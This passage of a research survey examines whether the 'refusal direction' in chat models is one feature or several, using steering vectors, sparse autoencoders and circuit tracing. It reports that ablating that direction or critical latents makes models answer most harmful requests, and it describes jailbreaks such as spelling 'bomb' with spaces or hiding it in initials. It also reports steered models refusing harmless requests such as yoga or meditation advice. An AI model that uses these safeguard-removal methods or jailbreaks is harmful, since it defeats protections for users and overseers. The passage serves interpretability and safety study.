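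Neither team's change of plan shows that features depend on the method. A team can believe that a model has definite features and still conclude that finding them all would take too long. The forum essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues against judging methods only by results, because the pressure to beat simpler methods on a metric drives out work aimed at understanding. It gives the example of natural language autoencoders, where a reader cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and the model's descriptions may include thoughts that were never there.

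The most serious difficulty for the third view comes from its own evidence. Its holders want interventions to decide what counts as a feature, but Hewitt's vectors and the searches that succeed in random networks are interventions that work for the wrong reasons. Held-out tests are a better standard because they can expose a lucky search, but success on them needs an explanation. If a direction built from one set of requests predicts and controls refusal on very different ones, the simplest explanation is that it has partly captured some stable structure in the model. And if a circuit built in another way makes the same correct predictions, that agreement looks like a coincidence under the view that features depend on the method.

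### Where the views make different predictions

The disagreement can be tested on behaviors that have been studied with both approaches. The simplest test is whether the direction for a behavior such as refusal is one feature. On the same-features view, a direction mixes features because the contrasting examples used to find it were poorly matched, and better-matched examples should bring it closer to a single feature. If the direction still has parts with separate effects after careful matching, "refusal" may be a name for several things that the model represents separately.

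A behavior may also have several quite different directions. For refusal, this would count against the idea of a single feature, unless the directions all act through the same later heads and MLPs. In that case, they would be different ways to act on a shared circuit, which would fit the second view. If each direction worked through its own heads and MLPs, the third view would look stronger.

Board games and arithmetic allow a stricter comparison because researchers know the state of the board or the correct intermediate sum, so they can check each method against the known answer as well as against the other method. If the two methods agree but both miss the known structure, they probably share an error.

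The direction along which a probe can read a concept may also differ from the direction that affects the model's behavior. Interference between features can put a modest angle between the direction a model writes and the one its later layers read, as in the example with a cosine of 0.87. The gap would be much larger if a probe read a concept accurately along a direction with no influence on behavior. That result would be hard to reconcile with the idea that both methods have found a feature the model uses.

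These matches are stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. Probes, difference-in-means vectors and SAEs often use the same activations and all look for directions, so they would tend to return directions even from a model that computed in some other way. The DeepMind team describes a more persuasive case, in which researchers using SAEs to study false answers came across latents that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with those latents changed whether the model answered a question or declined to. The search for the latents did not involve declining to answer, so it could not have built that effect into the result.

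## Is the refusal direction one feature or a mixture of several?

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in 13 open chat models ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them when the researchers erased this direction, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

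That warning may be a sign that the vector carries more than refusal, although a model that has started to refuse may just be giving the usual reason. Results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, are a stronger hint. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but to only 22.6% with it. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something other than this direction could still be preventing harmful answers in Llama 2. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models.

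These experiments show that the direction controls refusal under ordinary conditions, but they don't show whether it is one feature or several. It may well be a mixture, since harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways besides whether the model refuses them.

### Why an SAE can misread a steering vector

Passing a direction through an SAE to see which latents become active can give a misleading picture of what the direction contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which they built from 340 contrasting pairs of prompts at layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

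For each latent, the encoder computes w·a + b, where a is the activation, w is a set of weights and b is an offset learned in training. If the result is too low, the latent's strength is zero. For a steering vector v = a₊ − a₋, the offset cancels when we subtract one reading from the other:

(w·a₊ + b) − (w·a₋ + b) = w·v

Feeding v itself to the encoder gives w·v + b instead, and b can be much larger than w·v. Mayne and colleagues showed this by encoding a vector of zeros, for which w·v is 0. The strongest latent was the same as for the corrigibility vector, and its strength was 89.06 for the zeros and 95.04 for the corrigibility vector, so w·v contributed only about 6.

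Making v longer does not solve the problem, because the subtraction that produced v removed the part that all activations share, and scaling cannot restore it. In ordinary activations, that part points strongly against this latent's direction, and the offset of 86.20 brings the total back to about zero.

The other difficulty is that an SAE cannot give a latent a negative activation. Of the latents that were active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative kind, and the SAE sets these to zero. It may also activate the wrong latent. One latent fired strongly on the negative prompts, and its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with that of another latent that rarely fired on either kind. Subtracting the first direction therefore adds a component of 0.82 along the second. The SAE activated the second latent and missed the first.

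Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations before subtracting. The SAE then encodes only real activations, and the differences can be negative, but each comparison includes the errors of two reconstructions. Shukla's near-total failure to find concept latents in steering vectors may be due in large part to these problems.

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a 2024 forum study, decomposed refusal in three ways in Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model. The study inferred a refusal direction by comparing the model's weights with those of a public version altered to stop refusing. It then used gradient pursuit, an algorithm that bypasses the encoder and searches the dictionary for a few latents whose weighted sum comes close to that direction. At layer 16, gradient pursuit selected two latents. The authors interpreted both as related to refusal,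 with one more active on apologies. Another search algorithm, FISTA, selected the same two. The third method used the safer order of operations, encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and then subtracting the average latent strengths. The same two latents had the largest differences.

The match between the two search algorithms is unsurprising because they solved nearly the same problem with the same input, and the authors tuned FISTA to return two latents. The third procedure is a better check because it started from prompts rather than from the altered weights. But all three used the same SAE, so they could only select from the latents it had learned. The authors doubt that the results are robust because the original vector may not have been the best one to decompose, performance fell with more or fewer latents, and one classifier judged safety on only 100 responses.

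### Latents for harm and latents for refusal

If the direction mixes harm with refusal, researchers should be able to find separate latents for each and test whether one drives the other. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried this in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed a refusal direction, which worked best at layer 15 in Gemma and layer 11 in Llama. At every layer they kept the 10 latents with the highest cosine similarity to it, then used attribution to pick the 20 with the most influence on the first token of the refusal.

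Without this first step, attribution often selected irrelevant latents, because it measures effects on only the next token, while a refusal spans many tokens. The bottom-up method therefore worked well only after a top-down method had narrowed the search. The resulting latents agree with the refusal direction partly because Yeo and colleagues made that agreement a requirement for selection.

The effects of the latents on one another are more informative. Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harmful request. They called the latents that appeared in every category "refusal latents" (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and those that appeared in only some categories "harm latents". Pushing the harm latents below zero sharply lowered the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the usual start of a refusal. It also reduced the activity of the refusal latents by 48% in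 Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they did the same to random sets of latents 100 times larger.

Some latents tied to particular kinds of harm feed into more general ones that control refusal. But the experiment doesn't fully justify calling the two groups "harm" and "refusal" latents, because it separates them by how general they are, which only roughly matches the difference between harm and refusal. A latent that meant "this request is harmful", whatever the harm, would be active in all seven categories, so it would count as a refusal latent.

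Jailbreaks offer another way to distinguish harm latents from refusal latents. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests reworded to look innocent with blunt versions of the same requests. Refusal latents were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama when the rewording succeeded, but only 18% and 10% weaker when it failed. Llama's harm latents fell by just 10% even when the rewording succeeded, so the model seems to have represented the request as harmful and answered anyway. Gemma's harm latents fell by 49%, so the separation is less clear there.

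*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a similar result from the 2025 paper *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. That paper found a direction for harmfulness in the request and another for refusal in the chat-format tokens that follow it. A model could still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak suppressed its refusal. Arditi and colleagues searched only those later tokens and judged candidate directions by their effect on refusal, which probably favored the refusal component without entirely removing the harm component.

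Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched the same two models for every latent that refusal depends on. They again began with latents close to the refusal direction, from layer 16 in Gemma and layer 13 in Llama, and discarded those whose removal barely changed the probability of "I". Across 861 harmful requests, they were left with 2,538 different latents in Gemma and 110 in Llama. With these latents removed, Llama gave harmful answers to 70% of the requests and Gemma to 33%. Removing equal numbers of random active latents had almost no effect.

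The count of 2,538 for Gemma pools the sets found for hundreds of separate requests, so it doesn't show that refusal has 2,538 parts. The search also considered up to 200 latents per layer in Gemma but only 10 in Llama, whose output broke down when the researchers removed more. Part of the difference between the models therefore comes from the search.

A bigger problem for identifying the components of refusal is that nobody can yet say what most of these latents represent, even though they affect refusal. Some concerned harm or violence, but most had descriptions about programming or punctuation. In Llama, Prakash and colleagues also assigned latents to types of harm according to the requests that activated them. When three people assigned a sample of the latents by reading their descriptions and top examples, the two sets of labels matched only 13.42% of the time.

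Of the latents that the search marked as critical, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama were initially inactive on the requests in question. Yet when Prakash and colleagues removed only the other critical latents, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that the inactive latents are backups, which switch on when removing other latents would otherwise stop the refusal.

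It is unclear whether the backup latents normally serve as backups. In Llama, 74% of them became active on system tokens, and almost all of those fired on the marker that opens every text. These models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the marker's activation cannot contain any information about the request, and latents that fire there must be responding to the removal itself. Yeo and colleagues had excluded this token because its activations are abnormally large. The backup latents can still influence refusal. In Gemma, turning them up on this marker made the model call meditation potentially harmful, and at higher strengths made it refuse to discuss meditation.

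### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a missing detail or a task they cannot perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, using 32 requests that called for that kind of response and 32 harmless ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals tended to cluster together, separately from those for incomplete questions and missing abilities.

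Despite these angles, steering with any of the 11 directions had much the same effect in Gemma. On 200 test prompts, the refusal rate rose from 50% to at least 92% for prompts that the model should refuse, and from 50% to at least 93% for harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals emphasizing that it was not human, while those from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

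Most of these figures are close to the ceiling, so different vectors are bound to look alike. The pattern also has an exception in Qwen 7B, where the direction for incomplete questions left both refusal rates at their starting level of about 50%.

Ablation separated the directions better. On a pool of refused prompts of all kinds, removing any one category's direction reversed at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals, while removing a single direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81.1%. The mixed direction also did best in Llama 3 8B (69.5% against at most 39.1%) and Qwen (87.1% against at most 73.5%). Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the same direction reversing only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the pooled test. The mixed direction's advantage is more trustworthy than any single percentage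 because it appears in all three models.

Simple algebra shows how a mixture could succeed where its ingredients fail. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared refusal feature f and a part unique to that category, with all these parts perpendicular and equally long. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with f. Ablating one of them removes 0.71² of f, or half. When we average all 11, f stays the same while the unique parts largely cancel, and the cosine with f becomes

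1 / √(1 + 1/11) ≈ 0.96

Ablating the average removes 92% of f. So the results could come from one shared feature that each narrow contrast measured badly, as the same-features view predicts, or from several shared features that the mixture happens to cover.

The SAE results fit either account. Joad and colleagues identified the latents that fired more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small core of these latents recurred across categories, while a long tail was specific to one or a few. They encoded real activations, which avoids the errors that Mayne and colleagues described. Combinations of the top latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the corresponding directions, but much of this match is expected because the latents and the directions came from the same contrast between prompts. The core is also hard to interpret, since some of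 its latents were labeled as related to harm when the examples came from one benchmark and to missing abilities when they came from another.

### Perpendicular directions that all control refusal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for refusal directions by their effects instead of by averaging activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusal, ablating it prevented refusal, and ablating it on harmless requests left the model's output almost unchanged.

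Ablating the optimized directions had fewer side effects than ablating the difference-in-means directions. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, Gemma 2 2B normally scored 55.8. Ablating its difference-in-means direction lowered the score to 47.8, while ablating its optimized direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across the models, the optimized directions lowered the score about 40% less on average. The search penalized side effects, so some improvement was likely. But if much of the damage was avoidable, the difference in means probably contained something that refusal does not need.

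They then looked for regions of such directions, called cones. They started with perpendicular vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, and trained the set until every combination with non-negative weights controlled refusal. They found cones of several dimensions. This seems to rule out a single refusal feature, since perpendicular vectors have a cosine of zero.

Two orthogonal vectors, b₁ and b₂, can both control refusal even if the model has only one refusal feature. Suppose that feature, f, lies halfway between them, so that it has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Adding b₁ at strength 1 adds 0.71 of f, and adding more of b₁ can make up the difference. Ablating b₁ removes half of f, which is enough to prevent refusal if the model refuses only when f is above, say, 60% of its usual strength. This explanation becomes less plausible as the number of dimensions grows, because in a cone of N dimensions with f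 at its center, ablating one of the N vectors removes only 1/N of f.

Perpendicular directions can still interact, so Wollschläger and colleagues introduced a stricter test. Two directions count as independent if ablating either one leaves the model's activations along the other unchanged across layers. In the example above, b₁ and b₂ might fail, because later components that respond to f would change their output along b₂ once b₁ was ablated. Several refusal directions passed the test, which is the best evidence so far that refusal depends on more than one feature.

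The evidence still comes from optimized vectors, and Hewitt's experiments showed that optimization can produce vectors with almost any chosen effect. Wollschläger and colleagues also generated the target answers and refusals in their training texts by intervening on the earlier difference-in-means direction, so the new directions were trained to reproduce its effects. The next section covers whether they do so through the same later parts of the model.

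### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question instead of inventing an answer. By its own grading, Qwen3-1.7B got 235 of 784 questions right, got 402 wrong and declined 147. Kazei found three directions for refusal at the model's last layer. One came from a probe trained to separate refusals from wrong answers, one was the direction of SAE latent 2191, and one came from optimizing a vector to make the first words of a refusal more likely.

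The angles between the three directions ranged from 50° to 81° (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16). All three turned wrong answers into replies that opened like refusals. The probe direction did this for 29 of 30 wrong answers at a strength close to the activation's own length, and latent 2191 did it for all 30 at half that strength.

For each direction, however, only about 30% of the replies were real refusals. The rest began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. When Kazei forced the reply to begin with "As", without changing any activation, 37% became refusals. The directions seem to share an effect on the opening word more than an effect on the decision to refuse.

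The SAE analysis supports the same conclusion. Kazei ranked latents by how well they matched the refusal direction or distinguished refusals from wrong answers, and found a group of them associated with hedging, apology, formal language and politeness. Only latent 2191, which promotes the word "as", was near the top of all three rankings. A latent for apologies was active on 97% of refusals, but increasing its activation never made the model start with "Sorry". Kazei concludes that exactly one latent in the group writes the opening word that carries the causal effect, and that the others are only active alongside it.

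That conclusion is probably too strong. The apology latent did cause some refusals, all of which opened with "There", and Kazei did not test most of the others as thoroughly. Testing at the last layer also favors a latent like 2191, because only the conversion to token scores follows, so anything that promotes the right word will appear decisive. Results might differ at an earlier layer. The SAE was also a poor fit. It was trained on the base model rather than the chat version, and it captured only about half of the variation in the activations.

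A fourth direction, the difference in means, had a cosine of 0.46 with the probe. It also promoted words such as "current" and "present", evidently because all 147 refusals came from questions about events after the model's training data ended. The direction therefore captured the topic of the questions as well as refusal. Kazei did not test whether this kind of refusal has the same direction as safety refusals.

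### Which kinds of agreement hold

The methods' results agree best on the effects of adding a vector. Probes, averages, optimized vectors and latents can all make a model refuse more, including latents that researchers found without looking for closeness to a refusal direction. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for latents that fired often and strongly on the words of a refusal. In Qwen3-4B, adding one of them at layer 19 raised refusal of unsafe prompts on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, from 68.5% to 95%, and refusal of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. In Qwen3-1.7B, the equivalent latent at layer 18 raised refusal of unsafe prompts from 59.5% to 76%.

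This kind of agreement is weak evidence that the methods found the same feature, because a model can give the same stock refusal to any request. A drop in refusal can be even weaker evidence. When He and colleagues added a random latent in Qwen3-4B, refusal of unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 68.5% to 2.3%. Researchers who measured only such a drop could easily mistake general disruption for the removal of a refusal feature, so they also need to test random directions.

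The methods' agreement about the parts of the refusal direction is weaker than it looks, because Yeo and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both chose latents for their closeness to that direction. The three procedures in the Phi-3 study also shared one SAE dictionary, and Prakash and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 30% of latents recur when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random seed. The methods mostly disagree about the direction itself, except where they used the same contrast.

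The refusal direction, as researchers usually build it, is therefore very likely a mixture. Its clearest components are refusal itself and the harmfulness of the request, since jailbreaks can weaken the refusal component while leaving much of the harmfulness component in place. It is less certain that refusal would still be a mixture after harm and topic were removed. The success of Joad and colleagues' mixed direction suggests a substantial shared component, but the independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that there is more than one component.

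A better-balanced contrast could help to decide. Joad and colleagues sorted their test prompts into harmful ones that the model refused or answered and harmless ones that it refused or answered, but they built every direction from just two of these groups, refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. In those two groups, harm and refusal always go together. Using the average activation of all four groups, a researcher could compute

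refusal = ½ [(harmful refused − harmful answered) + (harmless refused − harmless answered)]

and obtain a harm direction by comparing harmful with harmless prompts in the same way. If refusal is one feature, refusal directions from different topics should then have cosines much closer to 1 than to 0.5, and ablating any one of them should work on the others' prompts. The researcher could also encode the same four groups with several separately trained SAEs and select latents without consulting the direction. If the same few latents kept appearing and reproduced the direction's effects at moderate strengths, the match would no longer be a product of the search.

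## Do different refusal vectors act through the same circuit?

Two vectors that point in quite different directions can still make a model refuse in the same way if the same later heads and MLPs respond to both. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this in the chat versions of three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They traced refusal vectors from the layer where the vectors enter the model to the words it outputs.

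In each model, the researchers built the usual difference-in-means vector from harmful and harmless requests. In Gemma and Llama, they also trained two more vectors by gradient descent for the same layer. The next-token vector makes the words of a desired answer more likely, and the preference vector makes a desired answer more likely relative to an undesired one. All three worked about equally well. Gemma normally gave no unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, but gave 80 to 84 when they subtracted any one vector. Adding a vector made Gemma refuse at least 97% of harmless requests. Yet the cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

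### Patching a whole answer

Ordinary patching compares runs on two prompts and scores one predicted token. With steering, both runs use the same prompt and only the vector differs, and a refusal is many tokens long. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared a steered run with an unsteered one at every token of the answer.

Suppose a user asks about the health benefits of yoga, and the steered model refuses. At the start of the answer, the steered run might favor "I" and the unsteered run "Yoga". The measure is then

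m = score for "I" − score for "Yoga".

The researchers next insert "I" into both runs, compare the most likely token from each run at the second position, and repeat this to the end of the answer. They skip positions where both runs have the same most likely token, because steering doesn't change the top token there.

For each connection from one part of the model to a later part, attribution estimates how much m would change if the connection carried its steered value instead of its unsteered one:

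effect ≈ (u − u*) · (1/T) × [sum of ∂m/∂v, measured at H + (i/T)αS for i = 1, 2, … T]

Here u is the sending part's output in the steered run, and u* is its output in the unsteered run. ∂m/∂v is the gradient of m with respect to the receiving part's input. H is the unsteered activations at the layer where the vector is added, S is the vector repeated at every token, and α is its strength. With T = 10, the formula averages the gradient over ten strengths, from weak to full steering.

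The averaging matters because parts of a model can have thresholds. For example, a neuron might output max(0, x − 0.6), where x rises from 0 to 1 as the vector reaches full strength, so its output changes by 0.4. Its gradient is zero in the unsteered run, so an estimate from that run alone would miss the neuron. Four of the ten steps lie above the threshold, where the gradient is 1, so the average gives the correct answer of 0.4.

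Cheng and colleagues averaged these estimates over all positions and answers, then repeated the process with the unsteered answers as the text. The circuit consists of the highest-ranked connections that lie on a path from the steering layer to the output. To measure faithfulness, they steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value.

### Circuits that can stand in for one another

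A circuit containing about 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the difference-in-means vector's effect: 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen. The other connections recovered almost nothing. These totals exclude connections before the steering layer, where steered and unsteered runs are identical.

The three vectors' circuits were very similar. A larger circuit for one vector contained roughly 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for another. Steering with one vector through another vector's circuit also kept most of the effect, whereas a random circuit of twice the size kept less than 10%.

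A shared refusal feature could explain both Joad and colleagues' results and how vectors with low cosine similarity to each other use the same circuit. If two vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity to each other is only 0.36. Both would still cause refusal through whatever parts of the model respond to the feature.

Cheng and colleagues found some support for this idea. They could set about 85% of the entries in Gemma's vectors to zero, choosing those that contributed least, and keep most of the steering effect. The remaining entries overlapped across the three vectors more than expected by chance. Removing refusal also seems to take fewer entries than causing it. In Llama, a difference-in-means vector with only 9 of its 3,072 entries left still produced unsafe answers to 83% of the harmful requests in one test,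 compared with 87% for the full vector. But adding the 9-entry vector to harmless requests caused refusal less than 5% of the time.

### What attention heads do with the vector

A steering vector can change which tokens an attention head attends to or what the head copies from them. To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues froze the attention scores at their unsteered values while steering. This reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.83%, while freezing the value path instead reduced it by 64%. Freezing the attention scores had the largest effect in Llama, but even there it only lowered the number of unsafe answers from 85 to 70 out of 100.

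The small role of attention scores follows partly from the way the researchers steered. A head adds up what it copies from each token, weighted by attention scores that sum to 1. If every token contains the same vector, and c is what the head copies from it, the total is

score₁ × c + score₂ × c + score₃ × c + … = c

wherever the head looks. (The total varies somewhat in practice, because the model rescales each token's activation first.) Moving the head's attention can still change what else it copies, but it barely changes how much of the steering vector gets through. In an ordinary request, by contrast, the word "heroin" appears at one token, and a head has to look there to copy anything about it.

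By the same reasoning, researchers can calculate what each head copies from the vector. They multiply the vector by the layer's normalization weights and then by the matrix for the head's value path. Only the scale of the result depends on the prompt. Cheng and colleagues call the result a steering value vector and used the logit lens to see which words it promotes.

Some vectors that looked meaningless became readable after this step. The top words for Gemma's next-token vector included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", but after head 1 of layer 16 it promoted "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". Llama's difference-in-means vector promoted "istan" and "Raymond" when read directly, but "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot" after head 15 of layer 15. This method also avoids the problems that Mayne and colleagues found when they ran steering vectors through an SAE, because the value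 path adds no offset and can represent negative amounts.

However, the readings are uneven. Cheng and colleagues chose the words they displayed from each head's top 20, and some of the full lists are mostly noise. In Gemma, head 1 of layer 16 produced words for "forbidden" with all three vectors, while head 6 of layer 25 produced words about harm with only two. Vectors that use the same connections may therefore send partly different information through them. Running unrelated vectors through the same heads would also help, because words about prohibition are weak evidence about a particular vector if the head produces them for many inputs.

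### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 90% between two circuits should be compared with a baseline that accounts for types of connection, because some types are useful for almost any task. Without that adjustment, two random circuits that each contain 10% of a model's connections would share about 10% of their connections. Gemma's refusal circuit contains about 392 of the 594 connections into MLPs and 92 of the 100 into the final output. A second circuit with the same number of each type, chosen at random within types, would share about 392 × 392/594 ≈ 259 of the MLP connections. Adding up all the types gives an expected overlap of about 44% in Gemma and 27% in Llama.

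Circuits for real but unrelated tasks make a better comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. They used the same attribution method and the same versions of Gemma and Llama as Cheng and colleagues, along with three other models. On average, the circuits for two tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.56, meaning 56% of the parts found in either circuit were in both. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

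Li and Subramani built their circuits from whole heads and MLPs, which makes overlap more likely. When they used single MLP neurons instead, circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except for two sets of questions from the same benchmark. Overlap is also lower when counted in connections rather than in heads and MLPs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports a median overlap of 0.11 between tasks.

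Cheng and colleagues divided the number of shared connections by the size of the smaller circuit. For circuits of equal size, a Jaccard index J corresponds to 2J/(1 + J) on their measure, which allows a rough comparison:

| Circuits compared | What they consist of | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different refusal vectors (Cheng and colleagues) | Connections | About 90% or more |
| Random, same size | Connections | About 10% |
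| Random, same mix of types | Connections | About 44% in Gemma, 27% in Llama |
| Different tasks (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLPs | About 72% |
| Different tasks (*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*) | Connections | About 20% |

The refusal circuits overlap more than any of these baselines, but the 90% figure compares circuits of unequal size, and a larger circuit can more easily contain a smaller one. Cheng and colleagues also used only one attribution method, and the choice of method may affect overlap more than the task does. When Li and Subramani applied two attribution methods to the same task, the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for different tasks with a single method.

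The exchange test is more convincing because a circuit for the wrong task often fails it. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found that circuits for arithmetic and for grammar did poorly on each other's tasks in several models, including Qwen3-8B. So the three refusal vectors very probably share a route through the later layers, but that route may not be specific to refusal. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, and a vector for speaking French or being polite, added at layer 15, might use many of the same connections.

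The three vectors are also less independent than one would infer from their cosines. To train the next-token and preference vectors, Cheng and colleagues needed examples of the model answering harmful requests, which they produced by steering with the difference-in-means vector. Training therefore partly fitted the other two vectors to reproduce its effects. All three are applied at the same layer, so in Gemma their routes could differ in only 11 of 26 layers. A harder test would use vectors applied at different layers, or vectors from learned features chosen without reference to the refusal direction.

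### How models refuse without steering

A circuit traced from a vector at layer 15 cannot show how the model first recognizes a harmful request. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the request to the reply. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. They then worked backward from the "I" that opens most of Claude's refusals to find the features responsible.

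When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those activate general features for harmful requests and refusals, which make the model more likely to output the word "I". Several dozen features consistently influenced refusal across 200 varied harmful prompts. They fell loosely into several groups, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no direction.

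This order agrees with Yeo and colleagues' finding that latents for particular harms feed into more general ones that control refusal. Claude's harmful-request features are also often active on the new-line tokens between the request and the reply, and Arditi and colleagues, working top-down, found their refusal directions in other models on tokens in the same span.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, studied refusal without steering in Phi-4-mini and in two of the models that Cheng and colleagues used. Frank swapped the outputs of individual heads between sensitive prompts and matched controls. In each model, one middle-layer head seemed to trigger later heads that strengthen the refusal signal. Removing this head weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen and two of three in Gemma. The effects were small. In Gemma, replacing the trigger head's output closed 8.45% of the gap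 between sensitive and control prompts.

The trigger heads are in layer 13 of Gemma and layer 17 of Qwen, before the layers where Cheng and colleagues add their vectors (15 and 20), so steering bypasses them. The two mechanisms share at least some later parts. Head 2 of layer 15 in Gemma and head 4 of layer 22 in Qwen appear both in Frank's circuits and among the heads that Cheng and colleagues examined because they were important for steering. In Qwen, the steering vector makes that head promote words such as "forbidden" and "illegal". Qwen has 512 heads from layer 20 onward, so a match between two short lists is unlikely to be chance. It is still only modest evidence of a shared circuit, because a head that matters for many behaviors would appear on both lists, and Frank's Qwen prompts concerned Chinese political topics rather than dangerous requests.

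*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) also finds a route from recognizing harm to refusing. It tested six models by swapping only the outputs of harm-detecting heads between harmful and neutral prompts. In five of the models, this changed how strongly later heads wrote along the refusal direction. Putting neutral outputs into the harmful run closed 19.5–34.6% of the gap between the two runs, and the reverse swap closed 39.4–70.6%. The experiment combines the two approaches by using a top-down direction to measure a circuit's output.

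MLPs appear to contribute substantially to both steered and unsteered refusal. At least half of the strongest connections in Cheng and colleagues' difference-in-means circuits lead into MLPs. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each block in 18 unsteered chat models raised the scores of refusal words on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. MLPs contributed more than attention in every model, mostly near the end of the network. Information about harm was easier to read from the output of attention, especially in early layers. This measure of contribution favors late blocks that directly affect word scores. Using different prompts and a different calculation, Frank attributed only about 23% of the direct signal in Qwen to MLPs.

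None of these studies compares steered and unsteered refusal connection by connection. A researcher could do so by applying Cheng and colleagues' attribution to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, counting only connections after the usual steering layer, and then swapping the two circuits. The circuits would probably differ in their attention scores. When Anthropic's researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence in one jailbreak, Claude mostly refused outright if attention scores were frozen, but kept complying if they could change.

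### Whether steering puts the model in a natural state

Even if steering and ordinary refusal use the same later parts of the model, steering may drive them in an unusual way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with vectors for two language tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical change in activations when the model performed the task naturally. Vectors of the natural size had almost no effect, and neither did copying in the model's own activation from a successful run at the steered layer alone.

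Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so these ratios may not be typical. Size is also less of a problem for the difference-in-means refusal vector, which at strength 1 is exactly as long as the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at the token it came from. But adding that difference to every token, including words unrelated to harm, is unnatural. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steered activations almost surely don't match those of any real prompt. The model could still process a steered activation in nearly the same way as a natural one close to it.

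The larger difference lies upstream, where ordinary refusals can have different causes. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude refused to explain how to make a "B O M B", spelled with spaces. The traced circuit contained no features specific to making a bomb, which implied that the verb hardly mattered. As expected, when the researchers replaced "make" with "detect", Claude refused this harmless request too, saying that it does not give advice about creating explosives. The circuit did not explain the refusal, however, because the trace back from the harmful-request features ended mostly in error nodes, which represent computation the learned features don't capture.

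A failure to refuse can also begin upstream of the circuit that a steering vector acts through. In the jailbreak that Anthropic traced, the prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a nonsense phrase. Claude produced the word letter by letter without representing it internally, so its harmful-request features did not respond until it had begun to answer. Claude switched to refusing in the next sentence, so the later parts that turn those features into a refusal were working. A circuit traced from a steering vector would contain only those later parts, so it would not explain why Claude had started to comply.

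## Misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning, seen as directions, learned features and attention heads

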